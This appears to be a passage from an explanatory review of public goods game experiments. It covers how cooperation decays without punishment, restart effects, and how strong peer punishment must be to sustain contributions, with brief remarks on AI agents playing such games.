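# How cooperation collapses when free-riding goes unpunished: evidence from people and AI agents

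## The public goods game and the threat of punishment

A public goods game is an experiment in which each member of a group privately decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, regardless of what each put in. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each member earns most by contributing nothing. Economists, psychologists and biologists use the game as a simple model of taxpaying, teamwork, recycling and other situations in which people who shirk, called free-riders, still benefit from what others provide.

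The free-rider problem is older than the public goods game. *Punish or perish?*, Sigmund's review of the field, cites Olson's argument that self-interested people will not serve their group's interest unless someone rewards or punishes them individually. It also cites Hardin's remedy for the tragedy of the commons, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Such coercion can work for a long time as a threat alone. It is harder to say what happens to cooperation, and over how many rounds, once someone does free-ride and goes unpunished. Researchers have begun to put populations of AI agents into the same games, so the question now concerns them as well as people.

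### What each player earns

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write a player's earnings in one round as

$$\pi_i = y - g_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j, \qquad 0 < a < 1 < na$$

where $y$ is the endowment, $g_i$ is player $i$'s contribution and $n$ is the number of players. The number $a$ is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), which is what each player gets back from one token in the pot. Because $a$ is below 1, a player who contributes a token loses $1-a$ on it. Because $na$ is above 1, the same token is worth more to the group in the pot than in anyone's pocket.

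*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from 16 participant pools around the world. Participants played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If one keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider earns 44 tokens (the 20 kept plus 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the pot) and the others earn 24 each. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20.

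| Others who contribute all 20 | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

Keeping the tokens pays 12 more in every row, so a player who cares only about money does best to keep them whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Each of the other three players loses 8 tokens as a result.

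Some authors give the multiplier on the pot instead of the MPCR, which is the multiplier divided by the group size. In Sigmund's example, six players have $10 each and the experimenter triples the pot, so a player gets back 3/6 of each dollar they contribute, or 50 cents. The four-player game above has a multiplier of 1.6 and so an MPCR of 0.4. With the same multiplier, players in a larger group have less reason to contribute.

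### Adding a punishment stage

In the other version of the game, Herrmann and colleagues allowed peer punishment, meaning that players could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing what each had contributed. Each deduction point cost the punisher one token and took three from the target, and a player could assign up to ten points to each of the others.

In theory, the threat of punishment is easily strong enough to deter free-riding. Holding back one token gains a player 0.6, so a single punishment point cancels the gain from holding back five. Suppose the three contributors each assign two points to a free-rider who kept everything. Each punisher drops from 24 to 22, and the free-rider drops from 44 to 26. The free-rider would have earned 32 by contributing, so anyone who expected this punishment would contribute.

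Fehr and Gächter priced punishment differently. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings from the round, and the cost per point rose as a player assigned more of them to the same target: one point cost 1 token, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. Three points reduce a free-rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, slightly less than the free-rider would have earned by contributing. Three punishers can assign those points for one token each, while a single punisher has to pay four. The strength of the threat therefore depends on how many players are willing to punish, as well as on how much each token spent on punishment takes from the target.

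Selfish players would not carry out the threat of punishment in a game with a known last round. Suppose the game lasts exactly ten rounds, and all players care only about their own earnings, can reason through to the end, and know this about one another. In round ten, punishing costs tokens and cannot increase the punisher's later earnings, so nobody punishes. Players expect this, so they have no reason to contribute in that round. Since play in round ten is already settled, punishing in round nine cannot improve it, and nobody punishes or contributes in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is called backward induction, and it implies that selfish players never contribute or punish, so adding a punishment stage does not change their contributions.

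The argument rules out cooperation sustained by this kind of threat, even though it can be a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Suppose every player plans to contribute 20 tokens and to assign two points to anyone who does not. A player who free-rides then earns 26 tokens instead of 32, and no one spends anything on punishment as long as everyone contributes, so no one gains by changing plans alone. But a selfish player who actually met a free-rider would keep the two tokens instead of spending them on punishment. The plans therefore fail to meet Selten's stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires them to be in each player's interest at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this requirement as a credibility test.

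The prediction depends heavily on its assumptions. Fehr and Gächter mention a model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which selfish players who can ostracise defectors keep cooperating until the last round of a finite prisoner's dilemma, the two-player relative of this game. Ambrus and Pathak (2006), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, show that if some players reciprocate contributions, selfish players have reason to contribute early so that the reciprocators will contribute later, and that this reason weakens as the end approaches. In *Refundable Deposits* (2026), players put up deposits whose accumulated value still disciplines them in the final rounds if the game is long enough. Laboratory subjects also depart from the selfish benchmark at both stages. Without punishment, they usually contribute a fair amount at first and then less and less, and with punishment, many of them pay to punish.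 The benchmark is still useful because it identifies the weak point, which is that someone has to be willing to pay to punish after the harm is done.

### Who pays for the threat

A player can contribute fully and leave punishment to others. This is second-order free-riding, and the payoffs in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) make its attraction plain. A punisher there earns what a non-punishing contributor earns, minus a cost $\alpha$ for each defector in the group:

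$$\pi_{\text{punisher}} = \pi_{\text{contributor}} - \alpha k_D$$

With no defectors, $k_D = 0$ and the two earn exactly the same.

Sigmund points out that in an evolving population of punishers, a newcomer who contributes without punishing does just as well as the others, so this type can spread by chance alone. If defectors occasionally appear, the newcomer does slightly better than the punishers because it avoids the cost of punishing. Eventually too few punishers remain to hold off defectors, who then displace both kinds of contributor. Contributions can stay at their full level for much of the time that punishers are declining.

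### Real, used and hollow threats

Three situations call for different expectations, though they are easily confused. In some groups, no punishment exists and everyone knows it, so players can respond to a free-rider only by stopping their own contributions. In others, players punish free-riders, which gives everyone evidence of how much free-riders lose. In a third kind of group, players expect punishment, but nobody has ever free-ridden, so the expectation is untested.

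While everyone complies, a group with proven punishers produces the same data as a group with an untested threat. Every player contributes 20 and earns 32, and nobody spends anything on punishment. Effective punishment pushes a group towards that state. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, a University of Nottingham study, compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a summary from the university, the possibility of sanctions was enough in the long games and players seldom had to use them. "So punishment just works as a threat", Simon Gächter, the lead researcher, told Live Science.

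A hollow deterrent is a punishment that players expect but that nobody would carry out. Only a violation can show whether a deterrent is hollow, because the record looks the same either way as long as everyone complies. An untested threat can still be real, however. In the experiment reported in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, players kept contributing although they could not see any punishment until the session ended, and they were right to expect it.

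An observer also can't tell from contributions made under the threat of punishment how many players would stop contributing if the threat disappeared. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) first sorted participants into conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and free-riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others gave. In a single round without punishment, the free-riders contributed 1.85 on average and the conditional cooperators 7.39. When punishment was available, the free-riders contributed nearly as much as the conditional cooperators.

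A false belief about punishment can last if nobody tests it. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2003) study such beliefs using self-confirming equilibrium, in which players are right about whatever they observe but may be wrong about the rest. In their example, members of a society believe that lightning strikes criminals dead. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes this belief as "never confronted with evidence" if nobody commits a crime. But patient young people have reason to try a crime or two, because they would benefit for years from knowing they can get away with it. They discover that the belief is false, and the norm collapses. A second example is closer to peer punishment. A witness is supposed to name the criminal but would rather accuse a personal enemy. While there is no crime, no one calls the witness and the threat of being named seems credible,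 but it fails after the first crime. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that patient learners undo this norm too. False beliefs are more likely to last when they concern events further removed from ordinary play, which people rarely get a chance to test.

In a public goods game, every player can test the threat of punishment in every round. In the four-player example, a player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 if nobody punishes and loses 6 if each of the others assigns two points. Over a single round, the test is worthwhile if the player thinks punishment is less than two-thirds likely. With ten rounds left and the other three contributing throughout, a player who is never punished gains 120 tokens, so the test is worthwhile even for a player who is 95 per cent sure of punishment.

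That last calculation assumes that the others keep contributing, which is doubtful. If they all stop after seeing a free-rider go unpunished, the player who tests the threat earns 44 once and 20 in each later round, instead of the 32 per round that continuing to contribute would have earned. The test is then profitable only in the final round. A player who foresees the collapse may therefore decide not to test the threat, even if they suspect it is empty. An impatient player, or one who makes a mistake, would still expose it.

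### Unraveling and how to time it

Cooperation unravels when each defection gives others a reason to defect. This can happen even if not everyone is selfish. Fehr and Gächter point out that without a punishment stage, people who would gladly discipline a free-rider can only respond by withholding their own contributions, which also hurts the members who were still contributing. They cite a model by Fehr and Schmidt in which a minority of selfish players is enough to prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating. When players can punish each other, a fair-minded minority can be enough to enforce full cooperation.

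How fast cooperation collapses depends on how strongly players react to what others have just contributed, as a hypothetical example shows. Four players have been contributing 20 each when one stops for good and goes unpunished. In each later round, the other three contribute whatever the rest of their group averaged in the previous round. The group's average contribution is 15 in the round of the defection, 10 in the next and 6.7 in the one after. If the three instead move only halfway from their own last contribution towards the others' average, the sequence is 15, 12.5, 10.4, 8.7. With the same free-rider and the same payoffs, the average contribution has at least halved one round after the defection in the first case and three rounds after it in the second.

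The number of rounds until cooperation halves is also a workable measure of how fast it collapses in real data. The starting level is the average contribution just before the violation or the withdrawal of punishment, and the count begins with the first round in which players can respond. In games without tokens, the share of cooperative choices can replace the average contribution. The measure doesn't show whether cooperation fell suddenly or gradually, so the size of the first drop is worth reporting too.

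A round is one step within a game, whereas a training episode is a complete run of the game. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), researchers train several agents together, and each adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Their cooperation may decline over thousands of episodes. That number measures how long the agents took to learn a new habit, so it is not comparable to how quickly a person reacts after seeing a free-rider go unpunished. An LLM agent, a large language model that chooses actions in a game, usually has fixed weights but can read a record of past events, so it can change its behaviour from one round to the next without training.

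Fehr and Gächter's sessions ran 20 rounds in about two hours, or at most six minutes a round, so a collapse over five rounds would have taken up to half an hour. Software agents could play five rounds in seconds. Even if their cooperation took just as many rounds to collapse, a person watching them would have far less time to step in.

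## Laboratory evidence on decay without punishment

When players cannot punish one another, they usually start by contributing about half of what they have and then cut back round by round. Researchers agree about this pattern much more than about its cause, which affects how fast cooperation collapses. Players who react to one another can lower each other's contributions within a few rounds, whereas players who each work out the game alone stop contributing only as fast as they learn.

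### How fast contributions fall

In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West pooled 237 published games with 17,940 participants. First contributions averaged 49 per cent of the endowment and then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round, a rate that would halve them in about ten rounds.

Individual experiments vary around this average. In *Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988), 70 students played ten rounds in groups of five, with 50 tokens each per round and an MPCR of 0.5. Thirty "partners" stayed in the same group throughout, while a computer moved 40 "strangers" into new groups after every round. Partners' contributions fell from 24.1 tokens to 5.8, and strangers' from 25.4 to 12.2. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), 140 students in Zurich started with a smaller share, about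 8 of 20 tokens, and cut their contributions by roughly 0.64 tokens a round.

| Game | First round | Decline | Rounds until contributions halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 237 games | 49% | 2.4 points a round | about 10 |
| Fixed groups of five | 48% | to 12% in round 10 | 7 |
| Reshuffled groups of five | 51% | to 24% in round 10 | 9 |
| Reshuffled groups of four, Zurich | 40% | 3.2 points a round | about 6 |

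Part of the decline in contributions is an end effect rather than unraveling. Andreoni's partners still contributed 13.7 tokens in round 9, then dropped to 5.8 in round 10, when keeping the others cooperative could no longer earn them anything. When subjects know which round is last, the overall decline combines this end effect with any earlier trend.

### Measuring preferences apart from play

A player who gives less in round 5 than in round 1 may have become more pessimistic about the others, or may have wanted all along to give a little less than everyone else and cut their contribution as the others cut theirs. Contributions look the same in both cases, so Fischbacher and Gächter separated the two by asking each player, outside the repeated game, how much they wanted to give.

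In the preference experiment, players filled in a table with 21 rows, stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the other three members, from 0 to 20 tokens. They also chose a single contribution that did not depend on the others. One randomly chosen member of each group then contributed according to their table, while the other three contributed the single amounts they had chosen. Any row could therefore cost a player real money, so a free-rider had good reason to enter zero in all 21. The group played only once, so players had no later rounds to influence.

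The same people also played ten ordinary rounds with the same payoffs. The computer reshuffled the groups every round, and players predicted what the others would contribute, with a small bonus for accuracy. In half the sessions, the two experiments came in the opposite order. The tables were much the same in both orders, so ten rounds of falling contributions had not noticeably changed what players said they wanted.

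Conditional cooperators made up 55 per cent of the participants and free-riders 23 per cent. Another 12 per cent gave more as others gave more, up to a point, and then gave less. The remaining 10 per cent followed no pattern that Fischbacher and Gächter could classify. Most conditional cooperators matched the others only in part. The average table is close to a straight line,

$$\text{contribution} = 0.956 + 0.425 \times \text{others' average},$$

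so if the others gave 10 tokens, the average participant wanted to give about 5.2.

The tables were a fair but inexact guide to behaviour. People whose tables rose more steeply also responded more strongly to their beliefs in the ten rounds, with a rank correlation of 0.39. On the whole, players gave more than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some may have been trying to encourage the others, even though the groups kept changing.

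Beliefs moved gradually. If $b_t$ is what a player expects from the others in round $t$, and $\bar g_{t-1}$ is what the others gave in the round before, the estimated rule is

$$b_t = 0.118 + 0.415\,\bar g_{t-1} + 0.569\,b_{t-1}.$$

Players gave a weight of about 0.4 to the latest observation and most of the remaining weight to their previous belief. They updated their beliefs the same way in the first and second halves of the game.

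Fischbacher and Gächter used both rules to simulate groups. They varied how players turned beliefs into contributions, and whether players updated their beliefs gradually, as real participants did, or expected each round to repeat the last.

| How simulated players contribute | They expect a repeat of the last round | They update gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone matches their belief exactly | No decline from 8 tokens | Essentially no decline |
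| Each follows a real participant's table | Much faster decline than in the data | Close match to the data |
| Everyone follows the average table | Fast decline that levels off | Good match until the last rounds |

The top row shows that growing pessimism about others' contributions is not the main cause of the decline. When players contribute what they expect others to contribute, the estimated rule for updating beliefs, taken literally, lowers contributions by at most 14 per cent over nine rounds. *The stability of conditional cooperation* also concludes that beliefs alone cannot explain the decline. In the bottom row, contributions fall even though there are no free-riders, only identical people who each give somewhat less than they expect from others. The decline can therefore start without free-riders, though they speed it up and help to explain why it continues in the last rounds.

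Figuieres, Masclet and Willinger (2009), in *Weak moral motivation leads to the decline of voluntary contributions*, add that a mixture of player types isn't enough to cause a decline in contributions either. If one player always gives 12 tokens and another starts at 4 and then matches the pair's last average, the second gives 8, then 10, then 11, and the average rises.

Free-riders still matter a good deal in practice. In an earlier version of their paper, Fischbacher and Gächter (2008) cite four experiments that grouped contributors with contributors and free-riders with free-riders. Contributions largely stabilised in the groups without free-riders. This is hard to explain if contributions decline only because people match others' contributions only partly, unless the sorting also removed the people who matched least.

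### The arithmetic of decline

A simple recursion shows how much speed these ingredients can generate. Suppose a share $f$ of a group never contributes, and everyone else contributes a fraction $k$ of the group's last average. Then

$$\bar g_{t+1} = (1-f)\,k\,\bar g_t, \qquad T_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln[(1-f)k]},$$

where $T_{1/2}$ is the number of rounds until the average halves.

If nobody free-rides but everyone gives 90 per cent of the previous round's average, an average contribution that starts at 20 tokens falls to 10.6 after six rounds and 9.6 after seven, with a half-life of 6.6 rounds. If a quarter of the group never contributes and the rest match the previous average exactly, the average falls from 20 tokens to 15, 11.3 and then 8.4, with a half-life of 2.4 rounds. If a quarter never contributes and the rest give 90 per cent of the previous average, the half-life is 1.8 rounds.

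A group with no free-riders would produce the same averages if every member gave 75 per cent of the previous round's average. Group totals alone therefore can't show who is responsible for a decline, which is why Fischbacher and Gächter needed the tables. The speed of the decline also depends on whose contributions people match. In the four-player example in the previous section, contributors matched the average of the *other* three, so the free-rider was one of three players in that average instead of one of four. That shortens the half-life from 2.4 rounds to 1.7.

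The recursion's largest omission is memory. If everyone follows the average contribution table from Zurich and reacts immediately to the last round, contributions fall from 8 tokens to 4.4 to 2.8, with a half-life of 1.2 rounds. Real players matched others' contributions more closely than their tables predicted, and including the estimated weights for this raises the half-life to 2.2 rounds. Adding gradual updating raises it to nearly six, which is close to the observed half-life. On these estimates, contributions in the Zurich groups took about six rounds to halve, rather than two, because people were slow to revise what they expected of each other.

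The recursion also assumes that every group has the average share of free-riders. If a quarter of the population free-rides and an experimenter draws fixed groups of four at random, 32 per cent of the groups will contain no free-rider and 26 per cent will contain two or more. Exact matchers keep contributing in the groups without free-riders, but their contributions collapse quickly in the groups with two or more. Averaged over all groups, contributions then take six rounds to halve, not 2.4, and never fall below 42 per cent of their starting level. Published averages can therefore decline slowly even when contributions in some groups collapse quickly.

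The recursion also has no last round, so it cannot produce the drop that Andreoni's partners showed at the end. Contributions shrink by the same proportion at every level, so there can be no tipping point. The players don't learn from their own earnings, and their contributions can never go back up, although real contributions do.

### What happens when the game starts again

After the tenth round of one run, Andreoni told the players that they had finished early and had time for another ten rounds, then stopped them after three. In round 11, the partners' average contribution was 0.2 tokens below its round 1 level, and six of the 15 partners gave exactly what they had given in round 1. The strangers' average contribution rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5 after the restart, then fell to 5.3 by round 13.

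Fifteen partners make only three groups, but the restart effect has held up since. Chaudhuri (2018), in *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game*, restarted the game twice with 188 students in Auckland. Among players whose groups stayed fixed between restarts, contributions jumped from 22.3 to 67.7 per cent of the endowment at the first restart and from 53.2 to 72.7 per cent at the second. Each restart put players in new groups, so the jump did not depend on old groupmates reconciling. The jump was smaller when Chaudhuri asked players to state their beliefs (25.2 to 38.6 per cent at the first restart), and it was not statistically significant among strangers.

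An explanation of the decline should be able to say why a mere announcement reverses it.

The learning account holds that players contribute at first because they misunderstand the game, and stop as they learn that free-riding earns them more. Players who have learned this should not forget it between rounds 10 and 11, so Andreoni took the rise in contributions after the restart as evidence against learning. Later work has made the learning account harder to dismiss.

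Burton-Chellew and West had people put money into a "black box" without knowing that other players affected what came out. These players could not be reacting to anyone. Even so, in one version their contributions fell from 46 to 15 per cent over 16 rounds. What mattered was how clearly players could see the effect of their own choices, which Burton-Chellew and West measure as

$$i = \frac{1-a}{(1-a)+a(n-1)},$$

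the share of the range of a player's possible earnings that the player controls. In the four-player game with an MPCR of 0.4, a player's own choice moves their earnings by up to 12 tokens and the others' choices by up to 24, so $i$ is one third. The black-box decline occurred where $i$ was 0.43. Where it was 0.11 or 0.12, players ended at just over 50 per cent, having apparently learned nothing on average. Across the 237 ordinary games, contributions also fell faster where $i$ was higher.

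In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) varied only the feedback participants received. Their 616 participants played nine rounds with Fischbacher and Gächter's payoffs and instructions. Some saw only what their groupmates had contributed, and others saw only their own earnings. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points a round faster among those who saw their earnings, and information about groupmates had little or no effect. This is the most direct challenge to conditional cooperation, because someone who understands the rules can work out their earnings from the group's contributions. Seeing the money may still have made the cost of contributing more vivid to people who already understood it.

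In *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, Burton-Chellew (2022) found that the restart effect still occurs when people know that their groupmates are computers programmed to replicate human decisions. Contributing cannot benefit a computer, so at least some of the jump in contributions must come from players who still misunderstand how the game pays after ten rounds. The preprint also reports that, with suitably programmed computers, Burton-Chellew could make contributions rise towards the end of a game.

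Confusion explains only part of this cooperation. Andreoni, in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, attributes about half of all cooperation to people who understand free-riding and choose to cooperate anyway. Figuieres and colleagues cite an experiment by Houser and Kurzban, also with computer players, that attributes a little over half to confusion. The two estimates are close, although Andreoni emphasises deliberate cooperation and Houser and Kurzban emphasise confusion.

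**Strategic play.** If selfish players contribute early only to keep reciprocators contributing, as in Ambrus and Pathak's model, the restart is easy to explain for partners, since ten new rounds make it worth cooperating again. This account also fits another of Burton-Chellew's results: the restart effect disappears when groupmates cannot see contributions, so that nobody can influence anyone else. (Players might also expect less of others whom nobody can see, in which case conditional cooperators would hold back too.)

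Strategic play explains other results less well. Strangers have little to gain from it, yet Andreoni's strangers contributed more than partners in every round. That comparison is shaky, because Figuieres and colleagues list several experiments in which partners gave more. But strangers' contributions also decline in those experiments, and strategic play doesn't explain that decline. Nor does it explain why nine of Andreoni's 30 partners still gave an average of 19.4 tokens in round 10. Five of the nine had free-ridden in an earlier round, so they probably knew they could.

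Fischbacher and Gächter's rules for imperfect conditional cooperation reproduce the decline in contributions well, but not the rise when the game restarts, because their updating rule carries round 10's low beliefs and contributions into round 11. Conditional cooperators will contribute more again only if the announcement of a restart makes them more hopeful, and Chaudhuri found that it does. Players reported higher expectations just after the first restart than just before round 10, and those who had begun the session as optimists accounted for most of the rise in contributions. The account can therefore explain the restart if we add that people treat a new game as a reason to expect better of others. It remains unclear why strangers seem so much less willing to do this.

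**Weak moral motivation.** Figuieres and colleagues build the reset into their model. Each player has an ideal contribution $x^*$, and a sense of obligation that drifts from the ideal towards what others actually gave:

$$\hat x_t = (1-\theta)\,x^* + \theta\,\bar x_{t-1}.$$

A high $\theta$ means weak morals, in the sense that other people's behaviour easily shifts the obligation. Players give somewhat less than they feel they should, because contributing costs money. If the ideal is 12 tokens, the shortfall is 2 and $\theta$ is 0.8, contributions run 10, 8.4, 7.1, 6.1 and so on towards 2. In the first round there is no earlier behaviour, so the obligation equals the ideal. If players treat a restart as a first round, they go back to 10.

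That describes well what Andreoni's partners did, but the model assumes the forgetting instead of explaining it. In its simplest form, where players do not look ahead, it also gives strangers as much reason as partners to start afresh. The model can, however, explain part of the evidence for learning. The shortfall grows as the MPCR falls, because each token then costs more to contribute, so contributions should decline faster in games with a low MPCR even if everybody understands them perfectly. The model does not explain why contributions also decline faster in smaller groups with the same MPCR, but Burton-Chellew and West's measure does.

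In most experiments, people probably both react to others and learn from their own earnings, and restarts probably revive hope and strategic motives along with some old mistakes. These two main mechanisms imply different speeds of decay after a group sees someone free-ride. If people are reacting to each other, the speed depends on how quickly they revise their expectations. If they are learning from their earnings, it depends on group size and the MPCR, and a large group with a high MPCR could keep contributing for a long time.

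Restarts also revive cooperation outside the laboratory. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The borrowers repaid loans jointly, usually in groups of five, and if a group fell short, all its members lost access to further credit. Among groups that took another loan, the share of the scheduled payment paid within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month, then rebounded by 4.24 points when a new loan began with largely the same members. With each restart, the rebound was larger and the decline that followed was faster.

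Sabin and colleagues attributed the decline to fading motivation, and people who had been repaying together for years were hardly still learning the rules. Borrowers described members as "relaxed" and "tired of paying". The comparison with the laboratory is loose, however, because loan officers reminded borrowers of their duties at each restart, and groups could shame or ostracise members who did not pay. Perhaps for that reason, a defection seldom caused the whole group to collapse. In 17.1 per cent of the groups interviewed, borrowers reported members who stopped paying and never returned. They reported a cascade of defections in 8.6 per cent and complete collapse in 2.9 per cent.

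## Laboratory evidence on punishment and recovery

Contributions usually rise as soon as players can punish one another, even after ten rounds of decline, and they drop when the experimenter removes that option. Punishment raises contributions only if it costs the target much more than it costs the punisher and players aim it at free-riders. Even when punishment keeps contributions high, a group may spend so much on it that its members would have earned more without it.

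### Switching punishment on and off

Fehr and Gächter saw cooperation both fall and recover among the same people. In their experiment, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2000, 112 students played the four-player game for ten rounds with punishment and ten rounds without. Forty of them stayed in fixed groups, while a computer reshuffled the other 72 after every round. Some sessions began with punishment and others ended with it. The students heard about the second game only after finishing the first, so knowing about it can't have affected how they played the first.

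In rounds with punishment, players saw what each groupmate had contributed but not who had punished whom. The order of contributions on the screen changed every round, so players could not track a groupmate from one round to the next. Free-riders therefore never acquired a bad reputation, and nobody could punish them for free-riding in earlier rounds.

| Groups | Change after round 10 | Contribution in round 10 | Average, rounds 11–20 | Contribution in round 20 |
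|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Punishment removed | 18.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Fixed | Punishment introduced | 3.0 | 17.6 | 18.3 |
| Reshuffled | Punishment removed | 12.1 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Reshuffled | Punishment introduced | 2.0 | 10.7 | 13.1 |

Fixed groups came close to full cooperation. In their last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of the players gave all 20 tokens. In one group, all four players gave nothing in the last round without punishment, then gave all 20 tokens in the last round with it. Players in reshuffled groups never settled on a common standard. Their most common contribution in the last round with punishment was 15 tokens, which only 14 per cent of them chose.

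Ten rounds with punishment had almost no lasting effect on contributions. Fixed groups that lost the ability to punish averaged 7.4 tokens over the next ten rounds, compared with 7.6 for fixed groups that began the session without it. An earlier collapse in contributions didn't prevent recovery either. Groups that had fallen to 3 tokens averaged 17.6 once they could punish, compared with 16.1 for groups that could punish from the start. These sessions therefore show no sign of hysteresis, in which behaviour fails to return to its old state when the old conditions return. However, the comparison includes only four groups that played the two conditions in one order and six that played them in the other.

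Contributions fell significantly in the first round after punishment was removed. Players in reshuffled groups gave 12.1 tokens in their last round with punishment and averaged 3.4 over the next ten rounds. If contributions only fell during those ten rounds, at most three rounds can have been above half the old level, so contributions had halved by the fourth round at the latest. The same calculation gives a looser limit of about seven rounds for the fixed groups. In the reshuffled Zurich groups that never had punishment, contributions took about six rounds to halve.

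The experimenters in these sessions told all players at once that punishment had been removed, so the immediate drop in cooperation reflects what players expected of one another before anyone had seen a free-rider go unpunished. Fehr and Gächter point out that learning models in which selfish players look only at past earnings cannot explain such a sudden change. If punishment stopped without an announcement, only players who noticed would change their expectations, so cooperation might take longer to fall.

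The switch also gave players a fresh start, which tends to raise contributions even when the rules stay the same. This probably made the drop smaller when punishment was removed and the jump larger when it was introduced. But a restart is unlikely to explain the whole jump. All six fixed groups that gained punishment gave more in round 11 than in round 1, whereas Andreoni's partners only returned to about their starting level after their restart.

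After punishment ends, groups may keep more of their cooperation if their members have also told one another how they ought to behave. In an experiment in *Punish and Voice*, players who could only punish gave 10.65 tokens shortly before the experimenters switched punishment off and an average of 3.75 over the last ten rounds, or 35 per cent of the earlier level. Among players who could also send messages about norms, giving fell from 14.46 tokens to an average of 9.08, or 63 per cent of the earlier level. Players who had messages but no punishment kept 51 per cent of their earlier level.

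### Why free-riders took the threat seriously

Students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments punished others even in the last round, when selfish players would not, and they punished people they would almost certainly never meet again. In fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two thirds of their earnings for the round. Players who fell short by less were punished less, and those who gave more than average received few points.

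Most players understood what they had to do to avoid punishment. In fixed groups, players who were punished after contributing less than 20 tokens gave more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens. In reshuffled groups the figures were 78 per cent and 3.8 tokens. Some might have given more anyway after an unusually low contribution, so punishment may not explain the whole increase.

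Fehr and Gächter think anger makes the threat of punishment credible. They asked 33 people who had not played the game to imagine that they and two others had contributed between 14 and 18 francs, while a fourth member had given 2. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their anger towards that person at 5.7 on average. When the others had given only 3 to 7 francs, the average was 3.8. When the same people imagined being the free-rider among generous contributors, they expected the others' anger to reach 6.3, slightly above the 5.7 they reported themselves. With so few respondents, this difference may be due to chance, but the threat is stronger if people overestimate how angry others will be.

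Players in the reshuffled groups had a small chance of meeting again, so some may have punished in the hope of benefiting later. To rule this out, Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which nobody met the same person twice within a game. Contributions and punishment looked much the same as in the ordinary reshuffled groups.

Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, used this stricter matching as their main design. They also simplified the price of punishment, so that each token spent now took three from the target. As Sigmund (2007) describes the experiment, participants played six rounds without punishment and then six with it. Contributions fell in the first half and rose quickly in the second. A player who punished a free-rider might make that person more cooperative, but only other people would benefit, so Fehr and Gächter called the punishment altruistic.

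### How strong punishment has to be

Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, found that this ratio matters a great deal. They varied it from one to four and kept everything else the same. Their 120 participants played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Six groups played at each ratio, and another six played without punishment.

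| Tokens taken per token spent | Average contribution, all rounds | Average, rounds 6–10 | Trend | Players giving nothing in rounds 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 1.9 | Down | 79% |
| 1 | 8.1 | 6.5 | Down | 40% |
| 2 | 11.8 | 11.4 | Flat | 23% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 17.4 | Up | 2% |
| 4 | 17.0 | 17.9 | Up | 6% |

First-round contributions did not differ significantly between the ratios, so players did not judge in advance how well punishment would work. The groups diverged from round 2. At a ratio of one, contributions declined much as they do without punishment, though they stayed somewhat higher. They held roughly steady at a ratio of two and rose only at ratios of three and four.

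The cost of deterring one free-rider helps to explain the pattern. To cancel the 12 tokens that a player gains by keeping everything, the other three must spend a total of 12 tokens at a ratio of one, but only six at a ratio of two, four at three and three at four. At a ratio of one, a player who punishes alone loses as much as the free-rider does, so the gap between them stays the same.

The weak punishment failed even though players used it heavily. In the first five rounds, players at a ratio of one spent 230 tokens on punishment and took 230 from their targets, while players at a ratio of four spent only 70 and took 280. Judged by how often people punished, enforcement would have looked strongest in the groups where it was failing. Cooperation can therefore decay much as it does without punishment, even when people pay to punish each other.

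Contributions varied widely between groups at the same ratio. At a ratio of one, two of the six groups gave 14 and 15.5 tokens on average in rounds 6 to 10, while the other four gave between 0.9 and 4.5. At a ratio of two, two groups gave 19 and 20, and the rest gave between 3.8 and 11.5. Stronger punishment seems to have raised the average more by increasing the share of groups that kept cooperating than by raising contributions a little in every group. If so, there is no exact strength at which punishment begins to work. Six groups at each ratio would also be too few to locate one precisely. Weaker punishment should be enough where the MPCR is higher.

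Nikiforakis and Normann's result helps reconcile earlier experiments. They note that Sefton and colleagues, who used a ratio of one, found no significant difference between games with and without punishment. The experiments in which punishment succeeded used higher ratios. Fehr and Gächter used a ratio of three in 2002, and the percentage deductions in their earlier experiment worked out to an average ratio of about four.

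### When players punish contributors

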